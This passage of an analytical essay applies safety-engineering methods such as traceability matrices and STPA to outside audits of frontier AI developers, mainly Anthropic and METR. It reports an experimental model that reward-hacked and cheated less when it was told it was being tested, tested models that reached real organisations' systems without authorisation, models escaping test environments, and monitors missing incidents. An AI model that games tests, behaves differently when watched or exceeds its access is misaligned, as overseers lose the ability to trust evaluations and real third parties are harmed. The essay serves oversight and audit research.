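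The word "checklist" therefore fits Anthropic's misalignment argument, which gives reasons that a reader can dispute, less well than it fits the step in all three companies' frameworks where somebody compares a model with a threshold, because a model on the safe side avoids the heavier requirements. Even that step takes judgement when the tests are inconclusive, a result that a simple checklist has no way to record. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

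Companies can also move the thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic judges that its models may significantly help such people but don't meet the new threshold.

The old wording was vague, and Anthropic announced the change. Still, a pump maker who loosened a requirement shortly before an audit would have to explain why the pump was as safe as before. An assessor should ask Anthropic for the same kind of explanation, and a risk report that measures models only against the current wording doesn't provide it.

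### Fitting the matrix to an AI model

The columns of the infusion pump's matrix have rough equivalents in AI.

| In the matrix | In AI documents | Example | What could be wrong although the entry is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Threat model or pathway | A model sabotages safety research | The list omits a more likely route to harm |
| Requirement | Capability threshold or safeguard | A filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons | The threshold is too high, or the filter doesn't cover every route to the model |
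| Code | Software around the model, and the model itself | The filter's code, and the model's weights | Nobody can say which weights produce a behaviour |
| Test | Evaluation | A score on a set of research problems | The score doesn't track the danger |
| Result | Risk rating | "Low" | The rating describes last season's models |

The fit is worst in the code row. In the pump, a programmer can trace the hazard of a mistyped rate to the code unit rate_entry and read how it works. A model has weights, often many billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well, and nobody can trace "refuse to help with a biological weapon" to a particular set of them in the same way. Researchers can sometimes link patterns inside a model to its behaviour, but these links are far too incomplete to serve as trace links.

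Tracing backwards also fails for the model itself. In ordinary software, engineers can search for code that matches no requirement. But an AI model picks up many abilities that nobody specified, and there is no list of its functions to compare with the requirements. The filters, logs, access controls and test environments around the model are ordinary programs, so engineers could trace them as they trace a pump's alarm.

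#### What a score stands for

The pump's battery test checked that an alarm went off at a set charge, not that it gave enough warning time. Anthropic has a similar row for automated research. It has to judge whether a model could fully replace its research staff. One piece of evidence is CoBench, a test in which the model has to find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its staff would score about 85%.

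That gap is evidence only if 85% is roughly the right figure. A model might score above 85% and still be a poor researcher, because finding the cause of an old problem is different from deciding which new problem to work on. A model that scores 70% might still transform the company's research by doing the routine work of hundreds of people.

Anthropic has had to look for new tests because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered improvements in models. It admitted this in August and said it was less confident in its assessment as a result, Axios reported. The February assessment of automated research had already run into this problem. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the assessment rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. A survey can fill the test column of a traceability matrix, but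 its answers depend on what those 16 people have noticed.

#### Too many situations to test

The pump has one keypad and a limited range of rates. People can ask an AI model almost anything, in any language, and an AI agent may then work for hours on real computer systems.

Suppose a model passes all 10,000 of its tests. Even if the tests were a random sample of real use, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, because a model with that rate would still pass every test about 5% of the time. At that rate, a service handling 100 million requests a day would have about 30,000 failures a day. And the tests aren't a random sample, because their designers choose situations they have thought of. In a study of its own incidents, Anthropic said that building alignment tests that give a representative picture of how a model will behave in use is an open research problem.

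#### When the model can tell it is being tested

Unlike a pump, an AI model may behave differently because an engineer is watching. Anthropic trained an early version of its Opus 4.8 model to seek high scores by any means, including methods the task's designers never intended. Mowshowitz recounts that, on one set of impossible programming tasks, this model cheated significantly less when the instructions presented the exercise as a test for cheating. The same model without the extra training showed little change.

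That model was experimental, so its behaviour doesn't show how often released models do this. Anthropic argues that models' awareness of being tested only partly undermines its alignment assessments, but acknowledges as a limitation of the report that this awareness may be more common than it believes.

Passing a safety test can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises the test. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious problem, and that the tests would expose such a problem 80% of the time. If the model passes, the chance of a problem falls to about 2%. If the model's recognising the tests cuts their chance of exposing the problem to 20%, a pass lowers the chance of a problem only to about 8%. The row in the matrix would be the same in both cases.

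A model may also have seen the tests before, as if the pump's designers had worked from a copy of the inspector's test sheet. Anthropic asked its Mythos 5 model to review a draft of the August report, with access to internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web, the model's criticisms included that a mechanism for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly and that some evaluations had leaked in. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

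#### How quickly the documents age

Airbus revised the A330's software over many years, but the aircraft that regulators had approved remained recognisably the same. AI developers replace their best models within months. These are Anthropic's published ratings of misalignment risk:

| Date | Most capable models covered | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
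| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The August report describes the situation on 15 July, so its information was a month old when it was published. Anthropic's framework tries to deal with this delay. When the company publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis. For certain internal models, it has 30 days to do so.

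The rule helps only if the company follows it promptly. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* alleges that Anthropic did not meet this obligation for Mythos. Even a timely update may reuse evidence from older models, much as Boeing reused data from an earlier aircraft configuration for the 737 MAX. Claim 3 relies partly on experience with less capable Claude models. That is reasonable if the new model resembles them, but Anthropic warns in the same report that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

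### Eleven months without a filter

In each of two failures that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, people relied on a condition that an ordinary check would have shown to be false. The failures had little to do with the difficulty of interpreting model weights. They resembled the error in the Nimrod's safety case, which described a fire suppression system that the aircraft did not have.

Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that examine exchanges between a user and a model, to block help with biological weapons. It first deployed models with this protection in May 2025. According to The Next Web, which quotes the August report, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to talk to models and judge their answers so that Anthropic can improve the models.

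A setting meant only for internal use switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged messages got through and no record of them reached anyone who might have asked why. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic found that many of the vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers.

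A matrix row for the filter could have looked perfect throughout. The hazard was help with a biological weapon, the requirement was to block it, and a test could have shown that the classifier recognised dangerous requests very well. To find the gap, somebody had to take a harmless test message that the filter should block and send it through each route to the model, including the contractors' route.

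Anthropic now says that its first risk report, from February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It has retroactively raised the February rating for this danger from "very low" to "low". Because the report missed this route, Anthropic had no reason to check whether the safeguard worked there.

The Next Web doesn't explain how Anthropic noticed the gap. To look for damage afterwards, the company had an AI model read every message that people had sent through the platforms in those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

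- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams;
- 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous answers;
- 62 came from neither.

Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the 378 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk.

That is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming group. If one in ten of that group's transcripts had been clearly concerning, a random sample of 30 would have missed them all about 4% of the time. This group matters because Anthropic concedes that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. The search also depends on the first AI model having flagged the right transcripts.

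Anthropic also concluded that the discovery made it more likely that "other, similar issues" existed without its knowledge. An assessor should conclude the same about other developers. The Next Web notes that none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, which may mean that the rivals have no such gaps or that they haven't looked.

### Offline tests that were online

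Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests how well it can attack computer systems. It runs these tests without some of the safeguards on released models, because it wants to measure everything the model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained.

The written instructions for some tests stated that there was no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that had built the tests, and neither company knew about the connection. As a result, models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during the tests.

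Another company's accident led to the discovery:

1. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its own models had escaped from an isolated test environment.
2. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its records for anything similar, and within a day it had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. The earliest dated from April.
3. In August, while gathering records for METR to examine, staff came across a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.
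4. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for an AI model to review, which turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The fourth incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a follow-up letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. When the office wrote the letter, the earliest known case was still the one from April. The complaint is hard to disprove, since Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's announcement. At least two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything either.

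Anthropic also had to correct its first account of the incidents, which in July described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. After a longer investigation, it concluded that misalignment had also played a part and that it should not have made such strong claims so early. Its checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity test with that combination of circumstances, so no row existed for the problem.

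The July incidents were among the reasons for raising the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". They also bear on Claim 5, which depends on Anthropic noticing trouble in time. The company tested its newer monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type would have missed the most worrying incident, although others would have caught it. This is some evidence that a monitor can miss the same kind of behavior every time, so that repeated attempts are no easier to catch than a single one.

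Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes that include requirements outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Such a requirement would fit easily into a traceability matrix, but its cell could be filled with either the partner's confirmation that the environment is offline or evidence that someone tried to connect to the internet from inside it and failed.

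The second, trying the connection before the tests begin, is a much better test and takes less work than searching the records afterwards. It could have exposed the fault in minutes. The three incidents in the first search involved only six of the 141,006 runs, so an auditor who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of opening any of the six.

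## What do outside assessments of AI developers check, and what have they found?

A third-party assessor is a person or body outside the developer that examines its system, documents or practices. An assessor's findings depend heavily on what the developer lets it see. For example, nobody could have learned from Anthropic's published documents in early 2026 that contractors were using its models without the biological weapons filter. Some assessors still work only from public documents, while others now work on site at the company.

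### Grading the promises

Anyone can read a published safety framework and grade it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies on behalf of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They turned established practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance into 65 criteria. They scored each company on each criterion as a percentage and recorded the relevant passages, their reasoning and a suggested improvement. Some criteria count for more than others in the overall score.

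One criterion is whether the company has a dedicated executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scored 75% because its framework describes a similar position in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it, and the median score was 0%.

The score depends on what the framework promises. If all 65 criteria counted equally, going from 0% to 75% on this criterion would add 1.2 percentage points to a company's total, whether the new executive could stop a release or only attended meetings. Stelling and colleagues list as limitations that a company may not do what its framework describes, and that they checked whether a commitment was present but not how good it was.

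| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best company on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. A company could score three times the median by making only promises that its competitors had already made.

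Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their frameworks tend to start from fixed categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and don't explain how the company would notice a danger outside them. This is like a traceability matrix with no described process for adding rows. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

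Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a field much younger than aviation. The grades also date from 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework.

### Checking whether companies keep their promises

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law tests compliance with rules that the company mostly writes itself. A developer that risks a fine for breaking a promise has a reason to promise little, or to use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already use such phrases, even for decisions as serious as pausing development. They add that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.

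SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Illinois SB 315 provides for an annual audit, also of compliance. Because AI developers replace their models so often, an annual auditor could spend much of the visit on models no longer in use.

Compliance auditors can still settle some disputes that outsiders can't. For example, Anthropic allegedly failed to publish a required discussion of the risks from its Mythos model. An auditor could resolve this with a copy of the framework, the publication dates and the internal decisions about which models triggered the rule. An auditor could also have found the missing biological weapons filter, if Anthropic had promised to filter all traffic and the auditor had insisted on seeing the filter work on every route to the model.

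In Europe, a developer can show that it meets the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, so they have less freedom to set their own standard than developers in California. Checking the framework against those criteria tests compliance. The code also calls for qualified independent evaluators to test the models themselves, which can assess safety if the tests are good. A signatory can skip this outside testing if its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exemption could matter a lot because there are few qualified evaluators.

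#### The White House accord

In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House in which they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

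| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum company standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of the board meet and review compliance | January 2027 |

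The companies' deadline for hiring auditors is a month before their deadline for finishing the standards for the controls. An auditor who starts in December may therefore have little to audit against until January, when the company will provide standards it wrote for itself.

The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that there is no deadline for completing the audits. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The scope that each company agrees with its auditor will determine whether the audit tests compliance, safety or neither. The board meeting in January is explicitly about compliance.

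### Reviewing the argument

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its reviews are substantive because it goes through the company's reasoning claim by claim, but so far it has relied mostly on evidence that Anthropic chose to show it.

#### A survey of 16 people

In May 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument rested mainly on a staff survey. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* makes it possible to follow the survey from question to conclusion:

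1. Anthropic asked 16 staff whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%.
2. Eleven people chose that answer and five did not.
3. Anthropic contacted the five. It concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.
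4. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.
5. Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct count was 15 out of 16, with one answer missing.

The miscount is the easiest of these problems to explain and probably the least important. Fifteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same answers as fifteen who put it at 1%, and the report used their answers to support a rating of "very low". Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk. If some of the other eleven had misread the question too, nobody would have found out, so the follow-up could lower the apparent risk but not raise it.

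METR also had a reason to distrust such surveys in general. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had been about 19% slower. The trial shows that skilled people can be badly wrong about how AI affects their own work. It doesn't show that Anthropic's staff underrated the model, because the programmers in the trial overrated AI.

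More fundamentally, METR objected to the threshold itself. Anthropic argued that the risk was low because its model could not fully automate research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress enormously without meeting that threshold, since it might write all the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction. In a traceability matrix, this would be a test that passes because the requirement is too weak.

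METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". By then Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months with no credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research, and METR had its own test results for the model. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion.

An overall verdict alone would have hidden that distinction. A company that reaches a true conclusion by a bad argument may use the same argument again when the conclusion is false. The later models covered by Anthropic's August report were more capable, and a new model doesn't have months of public use as evidence.

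METR listed nine issues in the original version of its review, then updated it to reflect the changes it expected Anthropic to make. Those changes addressed two of the nine, both about how Anthropic had described the survey: the miscount, and a missing "modest" before the improvements to the model's tools. The other seven concerned the survey itself or the reasoning based on it, and rewording the report could not have fixed them.

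#### The October and November reviews

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR published a review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, the one with eight pathways and eight claims. They called it "relatively lightweight". They had only the company's internal version of the August risk report, so they could examine the reasoning but could not independently check the facts.

The outside assessors' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the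 public evidence suggested.

How long this conclusion holds depends on why the risk is low. Safeguards can keep it low as models improve, provided that the safeguards improve too, but if the risk is low because of the models' limits, each new model removes some of the protection.

In November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which it had much better access than for its May review of the same subject. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

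*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one reason to doubt the public version of Anthropic's August report, which could be found only by comparing it with the private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

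The public statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. An auditor who compared the number with the limit would have passed the statement. But a reader who saw only "not yet" could easily have assumed the number was well below the limit.

#### Veto and redaction

| | May | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Automated research | Misalignment | Automated research |
| What METR saw | The report, a non-public supplement and answers to questions | The internal version of the report | The private version of the report and extensive internal data |
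| Anthropic's rights over the text | Veto and redaction | Veto and redaction | Redaction |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| METR's verdict on the risk | Very low | Low, as a best guess | Low, but an early warning threshold may have been crossed |

The redactions in the last column come from a longer study that METR published the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said they were aimed at confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

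As METR got better access, it learned more but could publish less of what it learned. Anthropic had little reason to redact the May and October reviews, because METR had seen relatively little that competitors could use. METR saw the most useful evidence in November, but most of it stayed secret. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to speed up.

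That defence is stronger than the usual appeal to commercial secrecy, because the danger under assessment was that AI research is accelerating, and publishing a method for faster research could add to that danger. But Anthropic also profits from keeping the method secret, and an outsider can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction.

Anthropic did not use its veto in May or October, even though METR had written that the evidence was inadequate. In May it had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so readers would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR said it wanted to move towards terms that covered only redaction, and the terms it published in November do not mention a veto.

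### Working inside the company

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun doing this with METR. It wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company itself does.

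Anthropic has given six people from METR, an outside evaluator, company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment staff, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis they publish.

#### What access adds

For METR's November study, its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so most of the work came before the October announcement. According to Brinsa, they received benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and time with the researchers who could explain them. One of the most useful facts was the date on which each model became available to most employees. Outsiders see a model only when the company releases it, which may be months after the model has started helping to build its successor, and some models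 are never released.

METR estimated from this evidence that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

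Interviews helped METR interpret the numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because setting up an experiment in an afternoon doesn't help much if the training run still takes weeks. If the survey in the February report had been about personal speed, a reader might have taken a figure like 12 at face value.

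Giving an outside assessor access to records can help uncover problems before the assessor has read anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the fourth incident of unauthorised access was discovered because staff were assembling records for METR.

#### What the work has covered

Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to verify that companies keep their safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models' alignment and training. METR's November study instead examined how fast AI is accelerating research, which is also important.

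The study was also small. METR's staff put in the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours, and held about fifteen interviews. At one record a minute, they could have read 66,000 records in that time, or about one in 7,300 of the 481 million that Anthropic searched for incidents. Assessors with so few hours have to choose a few questions, use AI to do much of the reading and trust that the records are complete.

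METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. An assessor who tests a model directly may learn things the company's files don't contain. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had found four incidents in its records, and this was not one of them.

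Assessors can also see inside several companies without embedded access. In February and March 2026, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents might escape their developers' control. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes. An assessor who works with four companies can notice that one lacks a precaution the other three take, a comparison that a team inside one company can't make unless other developers let it in too.

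#### Grading the assessment

"Audit" can mean anything from reading a policy to months of work inside a company, so *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is for a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is for continuous verification that would still work if the developer tried to deceive the auditor.

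These levels measure how much an assessment could prove, not how safe the model is. A dangerous model could pass a low-level audit that did not examine the problem, and a high-level audit could still end in failure. The levels in DO-178C instead depend on how much harm the software could do.

Outside assessments are still far from reaching the highest level. After reviewing Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR acknowledged that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. The November study examined the company in much more depth, but it covered a fixed period and relied on a developer that could decline requests. The breast implant fraud succeeded against auditors who had no plan for a manufacturer that lied. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has hidden anything from METR, and it volunteered the information about the miscounted survey answer. But a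 review that depends on the developer's candour gives the least protection when the developer is not candid.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) thinks it is not. The essay responds to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, government officials who work inside large banks. Its three main objections concern independence, staff and authority.

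#### Independence

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would force many of these people to step aside. METR also grew out of an organisation funded by Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. A former chief executive of the foundation now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. More recently, METR received $10 million through a RAND programme that the same foundation had funded. Gyges suspects the foundation meant the money for METR, but concedes this can't be proved.

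METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses in its reports any conflict it could not remove. But it uses a significant amount of free tokens, the units in which companies sell access to their models. Gyges objects that tokens are worth money. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the tokens Anthropic supplied for the November work mostly for data analysis.

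METR received no fee, whereas PIP chose and paid its own auditor. The free tokens are harder to dismiss as a threat to independence, because Anthropic says that an evaluator should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and analysing millions of records would be difficult without a large supply of AI. METR could reduce this dependence by paying for its tokens, but donors would then have to pay an AI company to find out whether that company is safe.

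Friendship may be the hardest conflict of interest to remove. Anthropic also wants evaluators who understand frontier models and how tests of them go wrong, and most people with that expertise have worked at the leading developers or alongside people who do. A rule as strict as the one for accountants would exclude many of them and leave assessments to people more likely to accept evidence that can't be true.

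#### Staff

Gyges correctly points out that METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also suspects that only a tiny fraction of the 35 work on evaluations. That looks exaggerated, since METR lists 25 technical staff, but some of them do research and not all can be at Anthropic. The shortage of auditors will probably get worse, because five other companies are due to hire them by the end of December.

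Anthropic has also started to use other evaluators, including SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consultancy with many times Anthropic's workforce. Large firms can supply the people, but most consultants haven't studied an AI developer's threat models. It might help for Accenture to check whether every route to a model has its filter and for METR to judge the arguments.

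#### Authority

Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't expel its supervisors. Gyges considers this the least of the objections, but it probably deserves more weight, because an assessor who can lose access has a reason to be tactful, especially when the findings are bad.

Public commitments limit this to some extent, since Anthropic has announced the arrangement and would be embarrassed to end it just before a critical report. METR has also criticised the company while a veto was in force. But in all three reviews above, METR agreed that the risk was low or very low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an assessor whose access can be revoked concludes that a developer's risk is high and the developer disagrees.

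#### Is checking claims the right job?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that assessors should focus on verifying what companies claim. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company has made a set of public claims covering all the important questions about loss of control. An auditor who checks such claims faithfully may still miss what they leave out, just as a reviewer of a traceability matrix may miss hazards that were never listed.

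Cotra would rather have outside investigators form their own hypotheses about what could go wrong, collect evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then check the evaluators' judgement, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. METR tried this approach when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in August. It published an appendix on its methods but not the prompts it used.

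This is the best answer to Gyges on independence, because readers who can see the evidence don't need to know who the assessor's friends are. But it depends on what the developer lets the assessor publish. Six weeks after Cotra wrote in September, METR published a study of Anthropic that left out most of its best evidence.

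## How can an assessor test substance as well as form?

An outside investigator of the kind Cotra wants can think hard about a system and still identify only the hazards its developer already had in mind. The methods below make that less likely or check whether the developer's claims about the system are true, though a company that only wants to pass an audit can turn any of them into a paperwork exercise.

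### Listing the hazards before reading the developer's list

Somebody who has just read 12 hazards will struggle to think of a thirteenth that doesn't resemble them. An assessor can avoid this by working in the following order:

1. Ask the developer how the system works and who operates it, but not for the hazard list.
2. Write an independent list and date it.
3. Compare the two lists, and ask the developer about every hazard that appears only on the independent one.

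The assessor's own hazard analysis can catch hazards that nobody listed and missing causes such as the A330's repeated data spikes. The assessor can use any method, but most of the older ones look for things that break. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start from a disaster and work back to the failures that could combine to cause it. Both methods are better suited to finding failures such as a worn pump motor than hazards like the Nimrod's, where the valve and the hot duct each worked as designed.

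#### How STPA works

Nancy Leveson, the MIT professor who criticised safety cases, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) in the early 2000s to cover accidents in which nothing fails. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps. For the invented infusion pump, they would go like this:

1. Decide which losses to prevent, such as a patient's death, and which states of the whole system could lead to them. "Air enters the patient's vein" belongs on this list. "The air sensor breaks" doesn't, because it is only one possible cause, and starting from it would draw attention away from the others.
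2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls what. The nurse gives commands to the software, the software gives commands to the motor, and sensors and screens carry information back.
3. Take each command and consider four ways it could be dangerous.
4. Work out what could lead to each of the dangers found in step 3.

Here is the third step for the command "stop the motor".

| Way the command could be dangerous | Example |
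|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | Small bubbles pass the sensor and the motor keeps running |
| Something gives it when it does harm | A false air signal cuts off a drug that is keeping the patient's blood pressure up |
| It comes too late or in the wrong order | The motor stops after the air has passed the last clamp |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The motor restarts before the nurse has cleared the line |

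The pump's original matrix lists stopping the motor only as a remedy. The second row of this table shows that stopping the motor can also kill someone, and the original matrix has no row for that hazard.

In the fourth step, the analyst examines the information each command is based on. The pump's software might keep the motor running because the sensor missed the bubbles, or because a restart wiped the last reading. For MCAS, the same step would have led the analyst to ask what happens when the only sensor in use gives a false angle.

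#### Does STPA find more than older methods?

The handbook claims that in every comparison, STPA found everything the traditional methods found and many more scenarios, at much lower cost. The people who developed and teach STPA wrote the handbook, and other researchers' results are less one-sided.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, had two people analyse the same automatic braking system for cars. The analyst using FMEA found 21 hazards and the one using STPA found 22. They had 13 in common, so the FMEA analyst found eight that the STPA analyst missed. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of industry experience and the STPA analyst had five years in research, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the methods.

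Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, gave 21 students three systems to analyse: train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. The students worked in groups of seven, and each group used a different method on each system.

| Method | Average share of the safety requirements found | Average time |
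|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |

STPA took 23% longer than FMEA and produced 36% more requirements. But the three shares add up to exactly 100%, so either the groups' lists never overlapped or the researchers counted duplicates separately. Either way, the experiment compares the lengths of the lists and can't show how many requirements all three methods missed.

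*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes the most realistic test, an FAA project in which experts from the FAA, EASA, NASA and two other aviation bodies applied STPA to real systems that other teams had already analysed by standard methods. The organisers then compared both sets of findings with problems that had emerged in service and that neither group had known about. The experts had found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed. Most also thought STPA would have caught the 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice, though they said so after the causes were public. The report relies mainly on participants' survey answers, the projects were small, and the lead author co-wrote the STPA handbook.

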